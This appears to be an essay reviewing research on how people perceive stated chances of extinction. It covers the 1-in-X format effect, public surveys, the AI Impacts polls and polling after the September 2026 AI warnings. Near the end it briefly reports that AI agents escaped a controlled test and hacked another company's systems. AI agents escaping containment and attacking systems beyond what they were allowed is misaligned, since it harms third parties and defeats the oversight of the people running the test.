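"1 in 200" seems higher than "5 in 1,000" even when each ratio is shown on its own. Attention to the changing number can't explain this, because no number changes. Researchers have mainly considered two other explanations. One is that the "1" makes people think of an individual victim and feel for that person. The other is that people can more easily imagine or remember examples of a 1-in-X ratio, and so judge the event more likely.

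In their 2023 lottery experiments, Pighin and colleagues made the description more concrete in steps, from a bare chance to tickets in a bowl to a picture of the tickets. The description affected how many people chose the lottery but not how much the format mattered, although one might expect a vivid description to change the size of the 1-in-X effect if the effect depends on imagery. With the picture, the two formats no longer produced significantly different probability ratings, but "1 in 20" still deterred people from the lottery when they chose without rating it first. Pighin and colleagues suggest that the picture helped people judge the odds, while a single red losing ticket still caused a stronger emotional reaction than five.

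*Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) reports ten preregistered experiments that tested both explanations, mostly by comparing "1 in 50" with "20 in 1000". The results gave little support to the empathy explanation. People felt no more empathy for a possible patient when they read "1 in 50". The size of the effect also didn't depend on how empathetic they generally were, whether the disease threatened their own age group, or whether they first wrote about how the patient would feel.

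The ease-of-imagining explanation got somewhat more support. Participants found "1 in 50" easier to picture than "20 in 1000", and real-life examples of it came to mind more easily. "3 in 50" had no such advantage over "60 in 1000", which supports the idea that a numerator of 1 is special.

Savadori and Pighin favour this explanation, but several of their results don't fit it well. The 1-in-X effect was no larger for COVID-19, which everyone could remember, than for an obscure infection called anaplasmosis. Asking people to picture a group containing the patients didn't change the effect. People also took equally long to produce an example of "1 in 50" and "20 in 1000", although examples of "1 in 50" had seemed easier to think of. The experiments show that ratios starting with 1 are easier to imagine, but not that this makes the event seem more likely.

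The lottery results also suggest that the effect doesn't require an individual victim. Participants rated their chance of losing higher when they read "1 in 20 chance" with no further description, even though a losing ticket isn't a person. The effect may therefore extend to a "1 in 10 chance of extinction", which doesn't refer to an individual victim either.

### Reconciling the effect with ratio bias

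Most ratio-bias experiments show people two ratios together, while most 1-in-X experiments show each person only one, a difference that Sirota and colleagues identify as critical. People looking at two bowls can see that one has 9 red beans and the other has 1, but those who read only "10 in 100" have no smaller number to compare with the 10, so it is less likely to seem large.

Yamagishi's participants rated "1,286 in 10,000" as worse than "24.14 in 100". They seem to be an exception because they rated causes of death one at a time. But Pighin and colleagues point out that Yamagishi gave the denominator only at the start of each session. People who then saw a list of death counts had little except the numerators to base their ratings on. His death rates also didn't have the form "1 in X".

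The 2023 lottery experiments used pictures of winning and losing tickets that closely resemble the jelly bean task, but each participant saw only one set of tickets. More people avoided the lottery with 1 losing ticket in 20 than the one with 5 in 100, which is the opposite of ratio bias.

An experiment on charity by Suk and others complicates this account. Donors chose between two campaigns that reduced the death rate from a disease by practically the same amount, one "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667" and the other "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". Although the donors saw the campaigns together, they favoured the one in the 1-in-X format. They may have compared the change from 181 to 667, which is 486, with the change from 55 to 15, which is 40. If so, they went for the larger visible number, as did the people who chose between bowls of beans.

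The apparent conflict therefore mostly disappears if people are drawn to large numbers when they compare options but respond to the 1 when they judge a single ratio. This is an inference from separate experiments, and Pighin and colleagues still regard the boundary between the two effects as unknown. The obvious test would be to show "1 in 10" to some people, "10 in 100" to others and both to a third group.

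The 1-in-X experiments are the better guide to how someone perceives the risk of extinction when they hear a single figure. Extinction should seem most likely when the risk is given as "1 in 10", less likely as "10 in 100", and least likely as "10 percent".

### Advice to people who communicate risks

The 1-in-X format is very common. In an earlier study that Sirota and colleagues (2018) cite, 80.4 percent of family doctors preferred it for telling pregnant women about risks to the baby. The NHS website used it for 45.7 percent of the risks it gave as numbers, and used equivalent ratios with larger numbers for 13.7 percent.

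Researchers who want patients to judge risks accurately mostly advise against the "1 in X" format. Brian Zikmund-Fisher, who studies health communication, called for retiring it in 2011 and 2014. Sirota and Juanchich recommend ratios with larger numbers, such as "5 in 100", because changing the format takes almost no money or effort. Pighin and colleagues advise doctors to use the same ratio format with each patient.

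Some of the same researchers see a use for the distortion. In 2023, Pighin and colleagues suggested that "1 in X" could nudge people towards safer choices about money, medicine or the environment. Dickson and colleagues give the example of parents who underestimate the danger of not vaccinating their children. But they warn that deliberately changing how people perceive a risk raises questions about autonomy and consent. A speaker who wants to inform people about p(doom) has little reason to choose a format that makes the same estimate sound higher.

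The advice to use "N in 100" is awkward to apply to human extinction because there is no group of 100 comparable cases to count. A percentage doesn't require readers to imagine such a group, and it works equally well for 1, 10 and 20 percent. News reports that quote several experts should at least convert their estimates to the same format, so that readers don't have to compare "1 in 5" with "10 percent".

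### What to expect from "1 in 100", "1 in 10" and "1 in 5"

People who hear the chance of extinction as one of these ratios will probably rate extinction as more likely than people who hear the equivalent percentage. The expected effect sizes in the table are rough judgements that assume people answer on a worded scale, such as "extremely low" to "extremely high".

| Comparison | Closest tests | Expected g |
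|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 percent | The same pair, for a side effect | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 1 in 10 and 10 percent | The same pair, for a side effect, and 1 in 10 with 10 in 100, for Down syndrome | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 1 in 5 and 20 percent | 1 in 7 and 1 in 3 with equal ratios, for infections | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The prediction for 1 in 5 is the least certain, because none of these experiments compared "1 in 5" with "20 percent". In the 2018 experiments, the format effect did not differ significantly between the four risks, which suggests that it extends beyond 10 percent. The lower estimate allows for the weaker effect that Suk and others found at higher probabilities.

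With a standard deviation of about 1.2, as in the malaria experiment, an effect size of 0.4 would be about half a point on a seven-point scale. If people answer with a number, the shift should be smaller, perhaps 0.2. Worry should rise with perceived probability, although the evidence for that comes mainly from the 63 maternity patients. Support for a policy may not change.

Researchers could test these predictions by showing each of the three ratios and three percentages to a separate group. About 100 people per group would usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.4, but detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 400. If groups of 400 gave "1 in 10" and "10 percent" the same ratings, the effect either doesn't extend to extinction or is too small to matter much.

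## Surveys that put extinction odds to the public

A few researchers have asked the public about human extinction itself, rather than the malaria, side effects and lottery tickets used in the experiments on number formats. They asked how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and how much governments should do to prevent it. In most of these studies, people estimate the probability themselves, so the results mainly suggest what someone may already believe when an expert tells them the chance is 10 percent.

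### How much worse extinction seems than near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. He thought the difference between the last two was bigger, because only extinction takes away humanity's future.

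Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 percent so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80 percent of people dying, and 100 percent dying. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the difference between the second and third means finding extinction "uniquely bad".

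Someone who counts only people alive today should choose the first difference, because it is about 6.4 billion deaths and the second is a further 1.6 billion. Most respondents chose it. Other groups read versions with one change each, and the table shows how many in each group found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
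| The victims become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions make the immediate suffering less prominent, and both raised the share in Britain, though in the United States the result for sterility fell just short of statistical significance. The reminder was only that humanity can recover from a disaster with survivors, which people could have worked out for themselves. It still doubled the share in both countries, which suggests that many people hadn't thought about the long term until someone mentioned it.

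People who give priority to preventing extinction seem to think about it differently. Schubert and his colleagues also recruited people who considered reducing such risks the most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the unchanged version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. An expert who warns of a 10 percent chance of extinction may therefore be thinking about all future generations, while her listeners are thinking about the deaths.

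In a separate sample of 183 Americans, however, 78 percent called extinction bad, and the average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.0 out of 7. Participants in the comparison task only had to pick the larger of two differences, so their answers can't show how much worse they think extinction is than near-extinction. Every catastrophe in the task was also certain to happen, so the answers don't show how people would have reacted to one that might not happen.

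### Sixth out of eight priorities

Most people want society to prevent extinction but consider other issues more important. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by importance. Extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.3, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

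The answers behind that average varied widely. The standard deviation for extinction was 2.7, the largest of any issue. If people had spread their answers evenly over the eight ranks, it would have been about 2.3, so many people must have put extinction near the top of the list or near the bottom. The insurance bids for rare losses had a similar split.

People also answer differently when extinction is the only issue in the question. In an earlier sample of 185 Americans, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". With no other issue to compare it with, they may have been agreeing that it is very important, without thinking about what they would give up for it.

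Coleman and his colleagues also asked how likely extinction is within about a century, and how likely it would have to be to deserve the highest priority.

| Sample | Median estimate | Median chance needed for top priority |
|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans | 5% | 30% |
| 143 Chinese | 15% | 40% |

Among the Americans, 71 percent thought the chance of extinction would have to be higher than they believed it was for its prevention to be the highest priority. But 63 percent of the same sample had agreed that prevention should already be the highest priority. At least 34 percent of the sample must have given both answers, which contradict each other. This makes it hard to treat 30 percent as a real threshold that a warning of 10 or 20 percent fails to reach.

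Two experiments tested whether the threshold matters. In the first, 1,000 Americans said how likely the death of everyone in the world would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. Half of them had first answered the same question about a city of one million. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who went by expected deaths and said 20 percent for the city should say 0.0025 percent for the world. Answering the city question first lowered the median threshold for extinction only from 20 to 9.5 percent.

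The lower threshold did not detectably change participants' priorities. They divided limited resources between preventing extinction and addressing five other issues on a scale from −3 to +3, where +3 strongly favoured preventing extinction. The averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, an effect size of 0.07.

In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with examples such as a volcano that is unlikely to erupt but would kill thousands. The training also left priorities unchanged. Its one clear effect was to lower the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 percent without training to 5 percent with it. Coleman and colleagues had not expected this. Perhaps practising with unlikely disasters made small numbers seem like more normal answers.

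Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but they didn't test whether giving people a higher probability of extinction would change those priorities. Instead, they changed people's thresholds and taught them a method. The untrained participants in the second experiment averaged −0.68 on the priority scale, compared with 0.54 in the first experiment. If the two scales ran in the same direction, the sample or the order of the questions changed priorities far more than either experiment's intervention did.

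*Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 online survey of 395 Americans, gives a more direct reason to doubt that people's estimates drive their priorities. People who thought extinction within 100 years was more likely wanted the government to give preventing it higher priority, but the correlation was only 0.18, so differences in the estimates accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in desired priority.

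### The AI Impacts polls

Most of those surveys covered extinction from any cause, but AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* covers only AI. The group, which researches the future of AI, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Each person first estimated how likely it is that very advanced AI, if people develop it, will cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and answered the question again.

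The starting estimates were high, with a mean of 24 percent and a median of 11. They depended partly on how people answered. Some typed a number, others moved a slider, and others pressed a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent. The people who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Nathan Young, who ran the polls with a colleague, suggested that seeing buttons for "less than 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable.

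After reading an argument, 65 percent of people in the main round kept the same estimate, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using powerful tools to cause a catastrophe. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a hostile agent raised estimates less.

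The argument from expert opinion came last, which surprised the pollsters because people who worry about AI often appeal to expert opinion. A reader of the post then noticed that, in the argument's wording, experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction. Anyone who had just answered 11 or 24 percent would learn that experts were less worried, and might sensibly lower their estimate. Another reader proposed that people first exaggerate their p(doom) and then correct it towards the experts' figure.

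The explanation is plausible, but the polls can't confirm it because no group read the same argument with a different number or with no number. If the 5 percent figure was the problem, telling people that experts say 50 percent should raise most people's estimates.

The samples were also small. Five hundred people were divided among eleven arguments, or about 45 per argument. If a third of each group changed their answers, the result for each argument depends on about 15 people. The pollsters call their work "small and scrappy" and say they did no careful analysis or error checking.

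Some of the changes were probably noise. People with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because it's hard to put a slider back in the same place. One person rated how compelling an argument was as 4 out of 5, then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. As a control, some participants read that AI might contribute a lot to music production, which gives no reason to fear extinction. This ranked as the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was also the third worst at raising estimates.

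The first round had a different problem, because it listed counterarguments under each argument. After seeing these, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. The pollsters removed the counterarguments from the later rounds in which they report that estimates rose. This again shows how easily the surrounding text can change the direction of the result.

Comparing 5 percent to 11 or 24 percent is also difficult because the poll asked about extinction or substantial disempowerment, while the expert argument was only about extinction. A person could put the chance of either outcome at 24 percent and the chance of extinction at 5 percent, and so agree with the experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey that asked AI researchers a similarly combined question, about the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and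 severe disempowerment". That wording specifies how bad the disempowerment has to be, but one reader of the AI Impacts post complained that "substantially disempowered" could describe things that aren't especially bad.

### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

Evidence that these estimates are loosely held comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with experts on catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent.

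The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate was 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023) compared the 2 percent with the AI experts' 3 percent and concluded that experts and the public seem to agree that AI is the greatest extinction risk.

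A follow-up survey of people from the same sample makes that agreement look fragile. The institute's full report describes two changes to the question. First, people saw ten examples of probabilities, some of them very small:

- 1 in 2: a coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000: a person dies from lightning at some point in their life
- 1 in 10 million: a random newborn becomes president of the United States.

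Second, instead of giving a percentage, people filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The second set of answers implies that a newborn is more likely to become president than humanity is to die out this century. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team.

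Either change could have caused it. The examples may have suggested what a small probability looks like, so that someone who considered extinction less likely than death by lightning gave odds longer than 1 in 300,000. The format alone could also have lowered the answers. People tend to answer in whole numbers when asked for a percentage, and in the 2018 survey, where they typed one, only 4 percent gave an answer between 0 and 1 percent for the next 100 years. With "1 in X", they can express a smaller probability by adding another zero.

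To separate the two causes, the institute would have needed four groups:

| | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | first survey | not tested |
| "1 in X" | not tested | follow-up |

With only two of the four combinations of examples and format tested, we can't tell whether the examples, the format or the combination mattered. People also answered the follow-up second, so they had had more time to think. One reader suggested showing one group the same examples as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for lightning, and another group "1 in X" examples of common events, such as a die landing on 5. If the examples are responsible, the first group should still give tiny estimates and the second should not.

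This result doesn't contradict the 1-in-X effect, because people in those experiments were interpreting a number they were given, whereas the graduates had to choose one.

A median can fall this far without everyone changing their mind. Suppose the graduates' first answers were like those in the 2018 survey, where 36 percent of people gave a 100-year estimate of 1 percent or less. If all of these people had meant "almost impossible", they could have switched to odds of one in tens of millions without changing their view. Only another 14 percent of the sample would then have had to join them to bring the median down to 1 in 15 million, and the other half could have kept estimates of several percent. The follow-up result may therefore reflect a split among the graduates that the first median didn't show.

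Even so, at least some people who had given more than 1 percent must have changed their answers enormously. By contrast, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely moved the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. A different format might have changed their numbers too. The employee guessed that it would have affected them less, because most of the experts already had considered views, but nobody tested this. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute lists better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts among the topics it wants to study next.

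### What people mean by their own number

Other surveys also suggest that many people have no settled estimate. In 2017 the researcher Spencer Greenberg asked separate samples of more than 200 people how likely extinction was within 50 years. With identical wording, one sample's median was 1 percent and another's was 0.00001 percent. He offered 18 answers, six of them below 1 percent. In a survey of four countries by Randle and Eckersley, by contrast, the lowest answer was 1 percent, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so anyone who picked it may have meant zero. The same survey labelled 2 in 10 a "Slight possibility", so a person who agreed with an expert's estimate of 20 percent would have had to choose an answer that called it slight.

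People can also seem far more worried when they respond to a statement than when they give a probability. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 48 percent of participants in a 2023 American survey agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". That is hard to reconcile with a median of 2 percent, let alone 1 in 30 million. The statement gave no time limit, and people may agree with such a sentence just to show concern. In the same survey, 57 percent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, so at least 5 percent agreed with both statements.

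Many people don't think of AI as a possible cause of extinction unless a survey question mentions it. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey in which 300 people listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. About 24 percent mentioned AI or something similar, such as robots.

In the 2018 survey, however, people reported a median confidence of 65 out of 100 in their own estimates for the next 100 years, and the most common answer was 100. Yet 49 of the 395 volunteered in the comments that they rarely or never thought about extinction. A reader of the survey suggested that both results make sense if people are sure only that extinction is very unlikely. Someone like this may write "1 percent" because it is near the bottom of the scale, and would have been just as happy with one in a million.

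### The experiment that nobody seems to have done

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives randomly assigned groups different probabilities of extinction from AI and measures their worry or their support for a policy. The AI Impacts polls came closest, but they gave respondents only one probability and measured only p(doom). Coleman and colleagues measured priorities but gave respondents no probability. Any prediction about how the public will respond to a stated chance of 1, 10 or 20 percent therefore relies on evidence about other risks, or on surveys in which respondents gave their own estimates.

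Such an experiment would need a group that hears the warning without a number. Comparing 10 with 20 percent shows only whether the larger figure causes more worry, whereas comparing each with no figure shows whether stating it worries or calms people. The researchers should also avoid asking everyone for their own estimate beforehand, because someone who has just typed "25 percent" will notice that the expert's 10 is lower, while a person reading the news may have no number in mind.

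### When the stated chance is lower than the listener's own

A warning could reassure some of the people it is meant to alarm. Suppose someone who hears an expert's figure moves part of the way towards it:

new estimate = own estimate + w × (stated chance − own estimate),

where w is the weight she gives the expert. If w is 0.2, the changes in percentage points are as follows.

| Stated chance | Own estimate 2% | Own estimate 11% | Own estimate 24% |
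|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | −0.2 | −2.0 | −4.6 |
| 5 percent | +0.6 | −1.2 | −3.8 |
| 10 percent | +1.6 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| 20 percent | +3.6 | +1.8 | −0.8 |

The 2 percent is the graduates' median for AI when they answered in percentages, and 11 and 24 percent are the median and mean in the AI Impacts polls. If everyone gives the expert's estimate the same weight, the last column is also the average change for a group like the one AI Impacts polled. Hearing the expert say 20 percent would then raise most people's estimates but slightly lower the average, because people with very high estimates would lower them the most.

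If people's own estimates resemble those in the AI Impacts polls, being told that the chance is 1 percent should therefore lower most people's estimates, 10 percent should leave the typical person's estimate about the same, and 20 percent should raise it. If their estimates are closer to the graduates' 2 percent, both 10 and 20 percent should raise them. People who think the chance of extinction is one in millions should be shocked by even 1 percent, if they believe it.

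The prediction about reassurance is the weakest, because it assumes people already have an estimate when they hear the expert's. Those who have never thought about the question may adopt the expert's figure, or become more worried because an expert took the possibility seriously enough to estimate it. If people who were told 5 percent before giving any estimate of their own ended up with a higher average p(doom) than people given no number, the idea that such figures lower people's estimates would be wrong for ordinary listeners.

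## Public reaction to the 10 percent warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, a warning that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone reached a mass audience. It began when Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from the rival AI company Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

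Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger said that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

Other prominent people had given similar numbers for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

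It's hard to say how many people heard Hubinger's number. The 110 million views were of Coxon's post, and one person can view a post several times.

### Deep uncertainty or a safety alarm

Axios observed that people inside an AI company can use a p(doom) of 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside increasingly hear it as a safety alarm. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe.

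An invented researcher shows what the shorthand might mean. She thinks it equally likely that superintelligence will turn out to be easy to control, with a 1 percent risk of extinction, or hard to control, with a 19 percent risk. Her p(doom) is

0.5 × 1 percent + 0.5 × 19 percent = 10 percent.

She doesn't think the risk is 10 percent in either case, and a few years of research could move her estimate close to 1 or 19 percent. An airline that has lost one flight in ten also has a 10 percent figure, but that figure comes from counting crashes, and the next few flights are unlikely to change it much.

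For a passenger deciding whether to board, the two figures are equally bad. The researcher's uncertainty may be a reason for more caution, because a passenger who waits can find out whether the risk is 1 or 19 percent. People who hear the warning as an alarm understand it correctly if the researcher really means 10 percent, but they are misled if she only means that she can't rule out extinction and could as easily have said 3 percent.

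The flight comparison can mislead in other ways. A hurried reader may picture a plane now on the runway, although Axios wrote about the next generation of aircraft. A flight lasts a few hours, while Hubinger's estimate covers a decade. If the risk is constant, the estimate comes to about 1 percent a year. Axios also changed "10%" to "one-in-10", which probably makes the same chance seem higher.

But the comparison with aviation does help readers judge the number. Most people know that planes rarely crash, so they can tell that a one-in-ten chance of a crash would be intolerable. Participants who saw a single figure for a chemical plant had no familiar risk to compare it with.

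### Polls that asked in words

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate. Politico combined these groups and wrote that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

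That total includes people who are much more pessimistic than Hubinger. His estimate of a little over 10 percent implies that humanity has nearly a 90 percent chance of surviving the decade. Someone who accepted it could reasonably call the risk moderate or significant, but not call extinction in that period "almost certain". The 17 percent may have had a longer period in mind, since the poll asked about humanity's eventual fate. They may also have been pessimistic already, or have chosen the strongest answer to show how worried they were.

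"Moderate risk" is hard to translate into a number. One respondent may use it to mean a chance of about 50 percent, while another may use it for a 2 percent chance because the outcome would be so terrible.

Differences in question wording can make opinion seem to have changed when it hasn't. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, before the September warnings, in which 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Politico's 63 percent doesn't by itself show that fear had more than doubled, because the same opinions could produce both results. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent should deny that it is likely, but could still call the risk moderate.

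Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with over 2,000 people in each country. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, between 55 and 65 percent of people in each of these countries and the United States saw at least a moderate risk, while between 22 and 33 percent saw a very low risk or none. On average across the six countries, 12 percent thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed. The American figure was 17 percent, so the average for the other five must have been about 11 percent.

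Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports more widespread worry. Thirty-eight percent of Americans were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This wording is easy to agree with, because something that could potentially threaten survival may never come close to ending it. In an earlier YouGov survey, only 41 percent were concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", even though the question covered any technology, including AI. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but YouGov's stronger wording probably explains a good part of the gap.

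"Concerned" is ambiguous too, because people can worry about an event they think is unlikely. We therefore can't infer from the 73 percent in Quinnipiac's poll what probability people had in mind. In another earlier YouGov poll, people ranked nine possible causes of human extinction somewhat differently by likelihood than by concern. Forty-four percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70 percent for nuclear weapons.

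### Sincere warnings or marketing

Many people called Hubinger's statement either a public relations blunder or an attempt to advertise Anthropic through fear. Axios notes that the statement came weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion.

In a Public First poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26 percent said the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

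Someone might believe that Amodei's warning is sincere but still think his number is wrong. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the AI industry's leaders. If both polls represent the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust AI leaders but think their warnings are sincere. It is reasonable to hold both views, since a company that admits its product is dangerous seems to be speaking against its own interests.

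The effect of a stated probability should depend heavily on whether people think it is sincere. People who take a warning for advertising have no reason to adjust their own estimate towards the number in it. Comparing how they rated the risk with how people who thought the warnings sincere rated it would give some idea of whether the warnings changed anyone's estimate, although people who already feared AI may also have been readier to believe them.

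### Pausing, slowing down and stopping

The share of Americans who want to halt AI development depends on the other answers a poll offers. Public First asked respondents to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Forty-eight percent chose to pause and 31 percent to continue. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 22 percent didn't know.

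CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) seems to give a different answer. CBS polled 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18 and concluded that Americans want to slow AI development, but that very few want to stop it completely.

Other pollsters worded their questions differently. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. Common Dreams reports that the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from two progressive lawmakers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had asked about a pause the year before.

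| Poll | Position | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute | Pause immediately until safety is proven | just under two-thirds |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing down would be a good thing | 55% |
| Public First | AI is "good enough", so pause to reduce the risks | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University | Slow down | 47% |
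| Quinnipiac University | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |

Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 77 percent chose either to stop or to slow down. Fewer than a third chose to stop when they could choose to slow down instead. Public First's poll offered only a pause, continued development and "don't know", with no option for slower development. This probably explains much of its apparent conflict with the CBS poll.

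The Data for Progress results came out the day after Coxon resigned, so the interviews almost certainly took place before his warning had spread. A large majority therefore seems to have supported a pause, at least in answer to that question, before Hubinger's 10 percent figure became news.

### Before and after the warnings

A few pollsters had asked the same question earlier, so their results are better evidence of whether opinion changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026.

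| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44% |

Quinnipiac's result fell by two points, which means little. Its March poll covered 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). The negative answer in the Reuters/Ipsos poll rose to its highest level since the question was first asked in March, but that rise may also be chance. If the August sample was about as large as the September one, the margin of error for the difference between the two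 months is nearly 4 points.

Neither question mentions extinction. Someone can expect AI to make her daily life easier and also think it has a 10 percent chance of killing her. The warnings could have frightened many people about extinction without changing their answers to these questions.

YouGov asked about the end of humanity in two polls three years apart. Between the polls, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Liberals may have heard more about the warnings or found them more believable, and many conservatives support President Trump, who had dismissed fears of extinction. The change may also have happened well before September.

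The size of the political divide also depends on the question. In Public First's poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and 17 percent of each group thought humanity's destruction was almost certain. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap in a poll from September 18 to 21, in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

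Concern about AI was still high in early October. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (October 8, 2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These questions were about the pace and control of AI, so the answers don't show whether fear of extinction had risen or faded since September.

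### What else people were reacting to

Even a clear rise in fear during September would not show that the 10 percent figure caused it. That summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. The Reuters report on the Ipsos poll mentions both this attack and Hubinger's estimate, and Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

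The hack alone could have caused a lot of worry. In Slovic's study of imaginary accidents, worry depended mostly on what an accident revealed about future danger. An AI that breaks out of a test and attacks a company reveals a lot about future danger, even if nobody dies. A person could conclude from that story that there was a "significant risk" without hearing any probability.

People also heard AI executives, including Amodei, Musk and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, call for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news about major AI companies calling for a slowdown and stronger oversight. This figure is a better measure of the audience than view counts on X, but it doesn't measure how many had heard "10 percent".

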